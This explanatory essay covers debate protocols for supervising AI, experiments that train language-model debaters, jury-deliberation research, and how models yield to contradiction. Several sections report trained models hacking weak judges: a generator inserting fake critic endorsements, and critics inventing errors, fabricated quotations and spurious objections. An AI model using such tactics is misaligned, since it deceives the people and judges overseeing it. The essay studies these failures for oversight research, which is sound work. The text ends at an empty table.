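Conceding here would be capitulation, because the honest debater has excellent evidence that the number is not prime. But a debater who stands firm loses almost as often as one who concedes, so standing firm brings little extra reward. Debaters have a strong incentive not to capitulate only when standing firm gives them a reasonable chance of winning.

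### Giving probabilities instead of objections

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed to restore that chance. One debater, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to identify the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge what remains.

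In each round, the prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, about right or too high, which counts as +1, 0 or −1. Its reward is

weight × direction × (outcome − estimator's probability)

and the estimator's reward is the negative of this. In the last round, the outcome is the human's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, it is the answer implied by a random draw from the estimator's own probabilities for the new subclaims, so the estimator loses if its probabilities are inconsistent and the prover correctly says in which direction. If the estimator gives 90% to a subclaim that the human rejects, and the prover has called this too high, the prover earns −1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.9 in the last round.

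For the prime number, the estimator can now give each range a low probability of containing a factor while also giving a low probability to the claim that no range contains one. Its error on any one range is small, so the prover has little to gain by disputing that estimate.

The guarantee requires an argument to be stable, meaning that if the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. If a claim rests on what most studies find, and two thirds of them support it, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with a hundred essential steps is much more fragile because one wrong step overturns it, so ρ is 100. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the current version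 corrects the error.

The weights start small and grow by a factor of ρ each round, reaching 1 in the last. The prover can also earn a small payment at the start. The estimator gives the probability that the original claim is true, the protocol draws an answer at random with that probability, and the prover receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches its own answer, where d is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels and a ρ of 4, the payment is 1/256. An honest prover who can solve all the subclaims and has a stable argument earns at least this much on average against any estimator.

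This prover can yield by accepting the estimator's bad probabilities as about right, though it can't withdraw its answer, which it gives before hearing the estimator. If the estimator gives the correct answer a 10% chance and the prover never challenges that estimate, the prover receives a tenth of the initial reward on average and nothing afterwards. It loses at least nine tenths of the reward it could have received.

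If the estimator yields instead, the prover gets the full initial payment for a false answer, which is as much as the theorem guarantees for a true one, so the payoff no longer separates honest provers from dishonest ones. If the prover knows which subclaim is false, it can also steer the debate there, call the estimator's certainty too high and earn another full point from the human's verdict. A deferential estimator would then lose heavily. But when neither debater can find the flaw, the estimator may lose only the initial payment of 1/256 by deferring, which is a weak learning signal.

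The theorem also guarantees less about the estimator than about the prover. It shows that for any given prover, some estimator of comparable computing power can keep a dishonest prover's average payoff low. The proof builds that estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so a developer can't run it. Training would have to find such an estimator, and the estimator would have to respond to the particular prover it faces. When one player commits to a strategy and the other gives its best response, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built a version of the prover-estimator game with reinforcement learning and language models, and found misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

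### Replacing the critic's opinion with a lottery

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same kinds of problem. In its protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for each debater, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does.

The first debater breaks its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The second debater calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, the first debater loses. Otherwise, the second debater picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the first debater must break that one down. After d levels, a human checks the last subclaim, and the first debater wins if it answered that subclaim correctly.

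Suppose the claim is that most of 99 published papers support some assumption, and the first debater says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so the debater must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random therefore has about a one in four chance of exposing an error. If the first debater says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error overturns the claim, and the second debater would have to check all 50. The protocol rejects this argument as too sensitive to errors, even though it may be correct.

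With a sensitivity limit of ρ and d levels of debate, each run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, that is one in 64. An honest first debater never loses, so a developer can repeat the debate and reject the claim after any loss. Two hundred runs would catch a false claim about 96% of the time, with at most 200 human checks. If every claim broke into 99 subclaims, checking every subclaim at the bottom level would take about 970,000 checks. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

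The second debater has almost no opportunity to capitulate in this protocol, because it never has to say whether it believes a subclaim. A deferential model that thinks all 66 answers are right will still expose a false one if it draws papers at random as instructed. A short program could make the draw instead, which would remove the risk that a model steers towards subclaims it finds harmless. The first debater also has little reason to yield, because it hears no counterarguments and loses immediately if its answers to the subclaims no longer support its claim.

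This is better protection than a reward for winning, because it doesn't depend on training away a habit. But the debaters and the judge must agree beforehand on a rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote, and many arguments in ordinary prose have no such rule. Programs and proofs usually have one, but a single error can ruin them, so checking them this way takes a lot of work. The protocol also gives up much of what a capable critic could contribute, whereas a critic in the 2018 game who spots the faulty line of code can go straight to it.

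### Training debaters to win

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan found that training debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then reported the first success. Their debaters argued over multiple-choice questions about a text, and each had a 50% chance of being assigned a wrong answer. Since debaters could not choose or change sides, the experiment tested whether practice makes debates more informative and provides little evidence about whether debaters would otherwise give in.

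In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested the incentive argument more directly. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The model wrote a solution as the generator, then read that solution and wrote a reply as the critic. It could reason privately before writing in either role. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the generator's final answer was correct. The judge stayed fixed during training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that rate and soon surpassed it.

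The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. The generator's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the rest, so if six favoured the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers compared this with two forms of training without a critic. In the baseline, the same judge rewarded the generator. In the other, an answer checker rewarded the generator for correct answers, which gave an approximate ceiling on what training with a judge could achieve. The researchers used the answer key only for this checker and to measure results, and the debaters and the judge never saw it.

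| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, but that gain is only two percentage points and comes from four debate runs, three baseline runs and a single run with the answer checker. The more important difference appeared after the peak. The baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a sign of judge hacking, whereas accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

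To measure how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers accepted, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, FP the number of wrong answers accepted, and FN the number of right answers rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts 65 right and 5 wrong solutions scores 0.76. If the generator learns to get 20 of the 30 wrong solutions accepted, the score drops to 0.34, although 75% of the judge's verdicts are still correct. In the experiment, the judge's score fell steadily in the baseline but remained stable for much longer with debate.

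One trick the baseline generator learned was to fake concessions by writing comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete and in almost all of them by 60%. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch. The generator wrongly answered 128 because it assumed that the ninth letter would always come first. Its solution included an imaginary critic who checked the reasoning and found no flaws, and the judge accepted the answer. A real critic that earns 1 − r has a strong incentive not to give such an endorsement.

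### What happens to honest agreement

The real critic frequently conceded early in training but rarely did by late training. This is the clearest evidence that rivalry can train debaters to stop conceding so readily. Some preliminary experiments also support this view. When the researchers allowed draws, or used a critic that didn't learn alongside the generator, debate did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse.

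But the critic also stopped agreeing when the generator was right. The default prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, explaining the decisive error in a wrong solution and confirming that a right one had no material flaws. An alternative prompt told it to make the strongest case against the solution or, if it couldn't find an error, to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking, without endorsing the solution. Training produced the same behaviour under both prompts. The critic pointed out genuine gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real.

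The reward explains why the honest prompt failed. The critic earns nothing if it confirms a correct solution and all eight verdicts go to the generator, but it earns 0.125 if it raises a weak objection that sways one verdict. The reward therefore discourages a justified concession as strongly as a capitulation.

A critic that always objects also gives the judge less information. Suppose an honest critic objects to 80% of wrong solutions and 10% of right ones. By Bayes' rule, its objection makes the odds that a solution is wrong eight times as high, before the judge considers its reasons. If the critic objects to everything, the fact that it objects doesn't change the odds. The judge can then learn only from the content of the objection, and must be able to check it.

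The judge in this experiment could often check the critic's claims for itself. In one debate, the generator had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers, and its answer relied on a value that no such numbers could produce. The critic explained this in a few sentences, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the solution. In another, the generator correctly solved a problem about logarithms, and the critic accused it of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge checked this too and found the accusation baseless.

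The reward overrode instructions to mislead. In one set of runs with a weakened judge, the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers and the critic to defend wrong solutions and attack right ones, in effect ordering the critic to capitulate whenever the generator was wrong. At first the critic missed blatant errors or conceded to plainly faulty mathematics. After training, the generator solved problems correctly, and its peak accuracy roughly matched that of debaters with ordinary prompts. Training also taught the critic to oppose the generator, but it did not make the critic honest. The critic kept inventing errors, and the judge believed many of them.

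A developer could instead reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, so that honest agreement would be rewarded as much as a valid objection. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a frozen generator. The critic learned slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or seldom changed. When they rewarded the critic directly for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned reasonably well, so its main difficulty seems to have been convincing the judge. Both rewards require an answer key, which developers won't have for the tasks that debate is meant to supervise.

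None of these training studies gives a rate at which debaters with opposed roles concede. Kenton and colleagues report only that concessions happen "frequently" or "rarely". A useful count would separate unjustified concessions from justified ones, as the scores of Ma and colleagues do, and track both through training. The critic's quibbles over correct solutions suggest that both kinds became rarer and that the critic learned, at least in part, to be stubborn.

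### How critics come to dominate

In the first experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's replies had no length limit. They grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Judges tend to favour longer speeches, so training on their verdicts rewards a critic for writing more as readily as for finding errors. A long critique can also raise more doubts than a weak judge can resolve. Once the critic wins nearly every debate, the generator gets almost no reward whether its solution is right or wrong, so it no longer learns to solve problems.

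The researchers therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for critics that went over. This restored the balance, although critics with the 150-word limit became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated. The cap also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

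Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, ran a similar experiment with less reassuring results. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator's accuracy improved, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections and judge hacking grew worse. The model in this experiment, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of the chosen problems, and Kenton and colleagues believe that Wells and colleagues restricted how long it could reason to leave room for improvement. The judge was also good at these problems. Because the two experiments differed in several ways, the comparison can't show whether short critiques, harder problems or something else restrained the DeepMind critics. In both experiments, though, rivalry shifted the risk from the debaters to the judge.

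### Letting the generator reply

One possible remedy is to let the generator answer the critic. In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in this, because the judge was already performing well. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, which left it hardly able to solve the problems alone. The weakened judge was most reliable with a critique and a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with no critic. With a rebuttal, it had nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge had without one.

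Critics easily swayed the weak judge when they had the last word. They invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and used capital letters for emphasis. When the generator could reply, it adopted some of the same style and attacked the critic, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. In one such debate, the critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a step in the calculus. The generator explained in a few sentences why the step was standard, and the judge correctly accepted the solution.

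Other evidence on rebuttals is mixed and comes from experiments without training. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating up to twenty solutions and keeping the one that did best with the judge. On ten programming questions, this selection lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone. Adding a critic prevented the drop, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?*, which covers programming, logic and mathematics, reports no benefit from rebuttals. The critic in those debates could agree with the solution, so it had less reason to raise the baseless objections that a rebuttal is most useful for answering.

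## The view that discussion works under the right rules, as in juries

A third view keeps cooperative discussion but puts it under strict rules, with the jury as its model. Jurors gain nothing by beating one another, and unlike people who only vote, they can correct one another's mistakes. They hear the same evidence, answer one defined question and usually have to agree. *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement* (2005) dates the settled rule of unanimity to the late fourteenth century. According to Povilonis (2026), 49 US states still require juries in serious criminal cases to be unanimous both to convict and to acquit. Otherwise the jury hangs, returning no verdict, and prosecutors may try the case again.

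Jurors sometimes yield to pressure, just as models do. The unanimity rule protects a dissenter from being outvoted, so the other jurors have to persuade her, wear her down or accept a deadlock. Whether discussion under such rules is worthwhile depends on how often they persuade her rather than just wear her down.

### From the first ballot to the verdict

The best-known finding about juries suggests that discussion changes little. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials to reconstruct how each jury had split on its first ballot. In *The American Jury* (1966), they reported that the majority on that ballot got its verdict more than 90% of the time. In *Jury Decision Making* (2001), Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies, two thirds of which used mock juries in simulated trials, and found about the same figure in many of them. If the majority nearly always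 wins, counting the first ballots would produce almost the same verdicts without discussion.

The figure for real juries is hard to interpret, however, because many discuss the evidence at length before they first vote, so that vote already reflects any changes of mind the discussion caused. Mock juries avoid this problem, since an experimenter can ask each juror for a verdict before anyone speaks.

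In 1973, the psychologist James Davis introduced a way to describe what happens between those first opinions and the verdict. A social decision scheme gives the probability of each verdict for every possible initial split. The overall chance of a verdict is then

P(verdict) = sum, over every split, of P(split) × P(verdict given that split)

Suppose each of six jurors independently favours guilt with probability 0.6, and a side decides the verdict if it starts with at least two thirds of the jurors. If neither side does, the jury hangs. The jury convicts if four or more jurors start out favouring guilt, which happens 54% of the time. It acquits if two or fewer do, which happens 18% of the time. The remaining 28% of the time, it splits three to three and hangs.

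Juries don't follow such a neat rule. The table shows how likely each split is in this example, then the outcomes of the six-person juries, most of them mock juries, that Devine and colleagues compiled. All figures outside the first column are percentages.

| Jurors for guilt at the start | Chance of this split in the example | Juries that convicted | Juries that acquitted | Juries that hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
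| 6 | 4.7 | 98.1 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 18.7 | 82.9 | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 31.1 | 44.9 | 19.7 | 35.3 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 14.8 | 51.9 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 3.5 | 79.4 | 17.2 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 92.2 | 7.3 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 97.9 | 2.1 |

If these frequencies replace the two-thirds rule, the six jurors in the example convict about 39% of the time, acquit about 36% of the time, and hang in the remaining quarter of cases. A jury whose members lean towards guilt thus becomes almost as likely to acquit as to convict, so discussion changes outcomes.

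The 90% figure can mislead, because counting only verdicts leaves out the many cases in which a minority held firm. In the same data, 1,066 juries began with a split of four to two or five to one. The initial majority won in 70% of them and lost in 8%, while 21% reached no verdict. Among the juries that did reach a verdict, the majority won 89% of the time. However, Devine and colleagues note that mock juries hang much more often than real ones.

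Legal scholars still reason this way. In *Measuring Fairness*, Edwards (2026) estimates the chance that a trial would have ended differently by using the jury pool's preferences to predict the jury's likely first split, then using that split to predict the verdict.

### Arguments or numbers

Majorities may win because they have more arguments or because they have more people. To test these explanations separately, Garold Stasser and colleagues formed mock juries with a two-thirds majority in 1984, and in some juries they had two members of the majority argue for the other side. Jurors changed their minds according to the number of arguments each verdict received, not the number of people who had initially favoured it. This is good evidence that jurors respond to persuasion, though counting arguments doesn't measure their quality.

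Other experiments found more conformity. Sarah Tanford and Steven Penrod had mock juries decide three charges in turn. The content of the discussion was most useful for predicting the verdict on the first charge, while the size of each faction seemed to matter more for the later ones. Norbert Kerr found that juries moved toward agreement slowly at first, then faster as they got closer, and seldom changed direction. The first juror to switch sides predicted the verdict better than the first ballot did. If that juror gives way for a bad reason, the rest of the jury may well follow.

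None of this establishes how often juries are right, because real trials have no known correct verdict to check against. Kalven and Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided about 3,500 jury trials. The judge agreed with the jury in 78% of them, while the jury was more lenient in 19% and more severe in 3%. These disagreements don't show that the jury was wrong, since the judge can be wrong too and the jury may have had good reason to be lenient.

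Puzzles with known answers allow a better test of accuracy. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 online discussions in which small groups tried to decide which cards they had to turn over to test a logical rule. Each person answered alone first. Scores were based on the share of cards judged correctly, and discussion raised the average from 0.59 to 0.71. In 48% of groups, however, the members' average score after discussion was below the best member's initial score.

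### Why a minority for acquittal does better

In the table, four jurors who favoured acquittal won 79% of the time, but four who favoured conviction won 45%. Juries that began evenly split acquitted more than three times as often as they convicted. Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr found the same pattern, which researchers call the leniency asymmetry, when they combined 12 studies in 1988. Initial two-thirds majorities won 94% of the time if they favoured acquittal and 67% if they favoured conviction.

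The standard of proof probably explains much of it. A jury should convict only if it has no reasonable doubt, so a juror who favours acquittal needs just one doubt that the others can't answer. The critic of a long argument has a similar advantage. If so, a small minority can win without being unusually stubborn, because the rules give its arguments more weight.

The asymmetry is well established in mock juries but may be weaker in real ones. Kalven and Zeisel found that 5 of 10 evenly split juries convicted, and a later field study by Marla Sandys and Ronald Dillehay found that 71% of 24 such juries did. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead*, replied that field researchers' coding of their data may have biased the results. The field samples are also small and depend on jurors' memories of a vote. Mock juries provide cleaner data, but their verdicts have no consequences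 for a real defendant.

### Evidence before verdicts

Juries also differ in how they organise their discussion. In *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington described two main styles. Verdict-driven juries vote as soon as they sit down and then argue for and against each verdict. Evidence-driven juries first review the evidence together and vote later. In their mock juries, 28% were verdict-driven, 35% evidence-driven and 38% mixed the two.

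The evidence-driven style should make it easier for jurors to change their minds for good reasons, because they can discuss questions such as whether a witness could have seen the knife before they have to side with anyone. A juror who has already voted in public has a position to defend and can see how many people oppose it. But there is little direct evidence that the evidence-driven style produces better verdicts, and Devine and colleagues list it among the topics that need more research. In one experiment, Tatsuya Kameda told mock juries in a civil case which style to use. Given the same evidence, the style affected how often they found the defendant liable, and the direction of the effect depended on whether liability required both of two conditions or only one.

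Discussing evidence too early can also do harm. Courts have traditionally told jurors not to discuss a case until they have heard all of it, but Arizona began to allow earlier discussion in 1995. Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation* summarises a 2018 article in which Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung found that early discussion can systematically bias verdicts. "Evidence first" should therefore mean that everyone has all the evidence before anyone comments on it.

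Even then, deliberation doesn't reliably remove bias. Kerr and colleagues exposed mock jurors to damaging publicity about a defendant before the trial. Discussion almost eliminated the publicity's effect when the prosecution's case was weak, but increased it when the case was moderately strong. In *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation*, MacCoun (1990) found that the defendant's looks affected jurors' judgements only after they had deliberated. Devine and colleagues conclude that juries are fairly good at reviewing facts and catching one another's factual errors but often seriously misunderstand the law. A group can correct a mistake when at least one member knows better, but on legal questions there may be no such member.

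Hastie and colleagues also compared juries that had to be unanimous with juries that needed only ten or eight votes out of twelve. Juries that could decide by majority finished sooner, and members of small factions spoke less, as one would expect, since a majority with enough votes has no reason to keep listening. Another experiment in the review found that unanimity led to more disagreement and more sharing of information, but also to more hung juries. Unanimity thus seems to improve discussion, but studies of its effect on verdicts have had mixed results.

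Splitting a jury into smaller groups can also protect a minority. Kameda and Sugimori formed six-person juries that began split four to two in a death-penalty case. Half of the juries first met in two groups of three, with both members of the minority in the same group, where they briefly formed a majority. None of these juries chose the death penalty, and most could not agree on a verdict. Juries that met as a whole from the start usually chose the death penalty. The case had no correct answer, so the experiment shows only that allies help a minority resist, whether or not the minority is right.

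### Who votes first

Davis and colleagues (1988) tested how the order of voting in a straw poll, a non-binding vote, affects six-person mock juries that were evenly split. Either the three jurors on one side voted aloud before the three on the other, or everyone voted at once. The juries acquitted 75% of the time when the jurors who favoured acquittal voted first, 61% when those who favoured conviction did, and 69% when everyone voted at once. The evidence and the initial split were the same each time, so order alone accounted for a difference of 14 percentage points.

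The juror who voted fourth had just heard three opposing votes and could not know that the next two jurors would agree with her. If she favoured acquittal and the poll took place before any discussion, she was five times as likely to change her vote as similar jurors who voted simultaneously. This effect disappeared after five minutes of discussion. Among fourth voters who favoured conviction, however, the effect was stronger after discussion than before. A little discussion may therefore protect people from a misleading run of votes if the rules already favour their side.

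A 1989 follow-up used juries split four to two. When the two minority jurors voted first, the third juror, who belonged to the majority, often abandoned it. Such a juror resembles Carol in the cascade model, who follows two earlier choices against her own signal. *Jury Size and the Hung-Jury Paradox* (Luppi and Parisi, 2013) applies cascade theory to juries and suggests that smaller ones may hang more often, contrary to expectation. If cascades help large juries agree, agreement among twelve people is weaker evidence than it appears.

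Simultaneous voting removes the effect of voting order, but the effects of secret voting are less predictable. Kerr and MacCoun found that, in close cases, six-person juries hung less often with public polls than with private ones, while twelve-person juries hung more often. Secrecy keeps jurors from copying each other's votes, but a dissenter may also not find out that another juror agrees with her.

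### How unanimity can convict the innocent

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that the unanimity rule, which is meant to protect innocent defendants, can make them more likely to be convicted if jurors think about when their votes matter. In the basic version of their model, jurors don't talk. Each has a private signal of guilt or innocence, all vote at once, and the defendant goes free unless everyone votes guilty.

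Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each of twelve jurors receives a signal that is right 70% of the time. All the jurors consider a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal. A juror with an innocent signal can affect the outcome only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If they vote according to their signals, there are then eleven guilty signals and her one innocent signal. One of the eleven cancels hers, and the other ten make the odds of guilt (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, so she should vote guilty despite her own signal.

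All the jurors can reason in the same way, but if all of them ignored their signals, a guilty vote would mean nothing. In equilibrium, those with innocent signals vote guilty just often enough to make one another indifferent between the two votes. For n jurors with signals of accuracy p, this happens when

(g / h)^(n − 1) = p / (1 − p)

Here g is the chance that a juror votes guilty when the defendant is guilty, and h is that chance when the defendant is innocent. With twelve jurors and p = 0.7, a juror with an innocent signal votes guilty 82% of the time. The jury then convicts 21% of innocent defendants and acquits 48% of guilty ones. If seven votes were enough to convict, jurors could do no better than follow their signals, and the jury would convict only 4% of innocent defendants and acquit 12% of guilty ones.

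In this example, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant under unanimity rises from 14% with three jurors to 19% with six and 21% with twelve. If jurors want to be 90% sure before they convict, a jury of twelve convicts about 0.5% of innocent defendants, but it also acquits 86% of guilty ones.

Coughlan (1997) replied in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* that the model leaves out two features of real trials, the first of which is the mistrial. If acquittal also requires unanimity, the juror with an innocent signal can also affect the outcome when the other eleven all vote innocent, because her guilty vote would turn a correct acquittal into a mistrial. Given her signal, this is about 2.3 times as likely as the other eleven all voting guilty. If she dislikes a mistrial equally in both cases, she does best to vote honestly.

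The second feature is communication, which can be as simple as a straw poll. Once every juror has reported a signal, they can all vote on the combined evidence. Nobody gains by lying if they would all want the same verdict on the same evidence. Coughlan showed that under conditions like these, unanimity makes fewer errors than any other voting rule. The result is less certain to hold when jurors disagree about how much proof a conviction needs, because a juror who sets a high standard may hide a guilty signal to prevent a conviction.

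Experiments support parts of both arguments. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave signals to juries of three and six people. Under unanimity, many people voted guilty despite an innocent signal, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. Yet these juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, found that without discussion, the voting rule made a large difference to the outcome. Discussion considerably reduced that difference and improved groups' decisions under every rule tested.

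That is the best experimental support for the third view, because it compares the same voting rules with and without discussion. But talking was free in that experiment. When Seral made groups of five pay to communicate, the voting rule mattered again, and people kept sharing information at a high rate only when the rule required everyone to agree.

### Which rules could carry over to AI

The independent ballot is the easiest rule to adopt. A developer can collect every model's answer before any model sees another's, and can enforce this more strictly than a court could. Multi-agent debate usually starts with independent answers already, but it then reveals them along with the reasoning, much as a verdict-driven jury does. A developer can also rerun the same discussion with a different speaking order to check whether the result changes, which no court can do with a jury.

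An evidence-driven debate would hold back the answers at first. The models might list the facts and intermediate steps they rely on, check the ones they disagree about, and only then answer again. In the concert problem from Du and colleagues, the models would have to check both calculations before any of them defended 38 or 40. This would reduce the pressure from a visible majority but not remove it, because on some questions the reasoning will reveal the answer.

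Allowing deadlock may be the most useful of the three rules. Ordinary multi-agent debate ends with a majority answer even if the panel is split three to two. A panel that is allowed to deadlock can report the split, and the developer can then send the question to a person or a stronger model. This also reduces the damage from capitulation, because no model has to give way for the process to end. The drawback is that some questions go unanswered. In the jury data, a split of four to two in favour of conviction led to deadlock about a third of the time.

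A retrial is valuable to a court because it brings in new jurors. A second panel made from the same model is much less independent of the first and may repeat its mistake. The members of a single panel are also less independent of each other than jurors, who have different experiences and notice different things. Copies of one model share their training and many of their blind spots, and if they all begin with the same wrong answer, there is no dissenter for a procedure to protect.

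Jurors also differ from models in how readily they yield. Courts don't train jurors to please whoever they are talking to, and people in cascade experiments trusted their own signals more than they should have. Tak and colleagues' puzzle study compared the human groups with groups of three language models, drawn from three sizes of Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b. The models followed the majority more often and settled on an answer earlier. Their discussions averaged between 5 and 13 turns, depending on the group, compared with 28 for people. When only one member had initially chosen a particular card, the human groups almost always mentioned it, but the model groups often never did.

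All of these models had answered privately before the discussion, so an independent ballot alone didn't prevent the problem. Announcing everyone's private answers at the start improved the results modestly. So did giving the group an accurate signal of how reliable each member's current answer was, but the researchers could produce that signal only because they knew the solutions. These models were small by the standards of late 2026. When Tak and colleagues tried groups of GPT-5, final accuracy was 98%, which left too few errors to study how the models influenced one another.

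For models that yield easily, the unanimity rule could even be harmful. It protects a human dissenter because she can refuse to agree, and the others know it. A model that gives way under repeated objections has the same right to refuse but may not use it, and requiring consensus only prolongs the pressure. Its final vote then carries as little information as that of a strategic juror who votes guilty despite an innocent signal. A developer would do better to let the panel disagree and compare its final votes with the independent ballots than to continue the discussion until everyone agrees.

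## Whether language models give way too easily

Advocates of voting and advocates of rivalry both assume that models give up correct answers more readily than the evidence warrants. Most experiments that directly contradict a model support this assumption. In a few, though, the models hardly changed their answers, including GPT-4o, which changes its answers very readily in other experiments. The assumption therefore holds only in some situations, and debate designers can partly control which situation the debaters are in.

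### One contrary opinion

Kumaran and colleagues made the most precise measurement, with their latitude questions and fictitious adviser. The wrong latitude was always 50% above or below the right one, and Gemma 3 12B chose correctly about three quarters of the time on its own. A second prompt introduced the adviser and stated its accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points. The researchers could make the adviser agree or disagree with Gemma, or leave its answer blank. They also chose whether to show Gemma its own first answer or only "xx" in its place, which no experiment on people could do because people remember what they have just said.

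When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 85% of the time if it couldn't see its first answer and 39% of the time if it could. Some of those switches were justified, since anyone should follow an adviser that is always right. Comparing Gemma's changes in confidence with Bayes' rule is more informative. When the first answer was hidden, the 2.58-fold overweighting mentioned earlier occurred almost entirely with opposing advice. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

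In the earlier example, a model is 80% sure of its answer and hears the opposite from an adviser who is right 70% of the time. Its confidence should fall by about 17 points, to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would be about 43 points, leaving the model at 37%, so it would switch to the other answer. If the same adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to 90%, and Gemma's slight overweighting of support would have taken it to 91%.

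The ratio of 2.58 is an average over advisers of every accuracy, so the 37% is only an illustration. But a separate analysis suggests that Gemma would have switched. Under Bayes' rule, a model choosing between two options should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, it usually followed a 70% adviser unless it was more than 96% sure, and a 60% adviser unless it was more than 92% sure. It even followed a 50% adviser unless it was more than 77% sure, although the prompt explained that 50% was random chance. Gemma nearly always switched when its confidence was below these thresholds, and quickly became unlikely to switch above them.

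Gemma's confidence departed from the ideal because the adviser contradicted the model, not because the second prompt said it could change its answer if it wanted to. That wording might have hinted that the first answer was wrong, since people seldom say this to someone who is right. But the prompt included the same wording when the adviser's answer was blank, and Gemma's average confidence then matched the ideal almost exactly.

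Sycophancy should also lead a model to give too much weight to support from others, and Gemma hardly did this. Kumaran and colleagues therefore doubt that sycophancy alone explains the results. They suggest a general oversensitivity to contradiction, which training on human feedback may contribute to. This explanation is more worrying for debate, because the opponent's role is to contradict the debater.

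### Attachment to a visible answer

Gemma also made the opposite mistake. When it could see its first answer and the adviser's was blank, it never switched, and its confidence was 21 points too high. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. When the adviser disagreed, the two errors partly cancelled out, and Gemma was about nine points too confident in its first answer.

They ran further tests to find the cause of this attachment. In one, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers displayed the wrong number as its first answer. Gemma changed that answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% when they displayed its real first answer, so it was not just copying what it saw. In another, they used made-up cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt, to check whether the bias arose because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training. The bias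 was as strong as before. It disappeared only when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. Gemma then switched about a third of the time, whether or not it could see that answer.

The other models the researchers tested differed in how much seeing their own answer kept them from changing it. The table gives the share of answers each model changed under opposing advice.

| Model | First answer hidden | First answer visible | Overweighting of opposing advice, answer hidden |
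|---|---|---|---|
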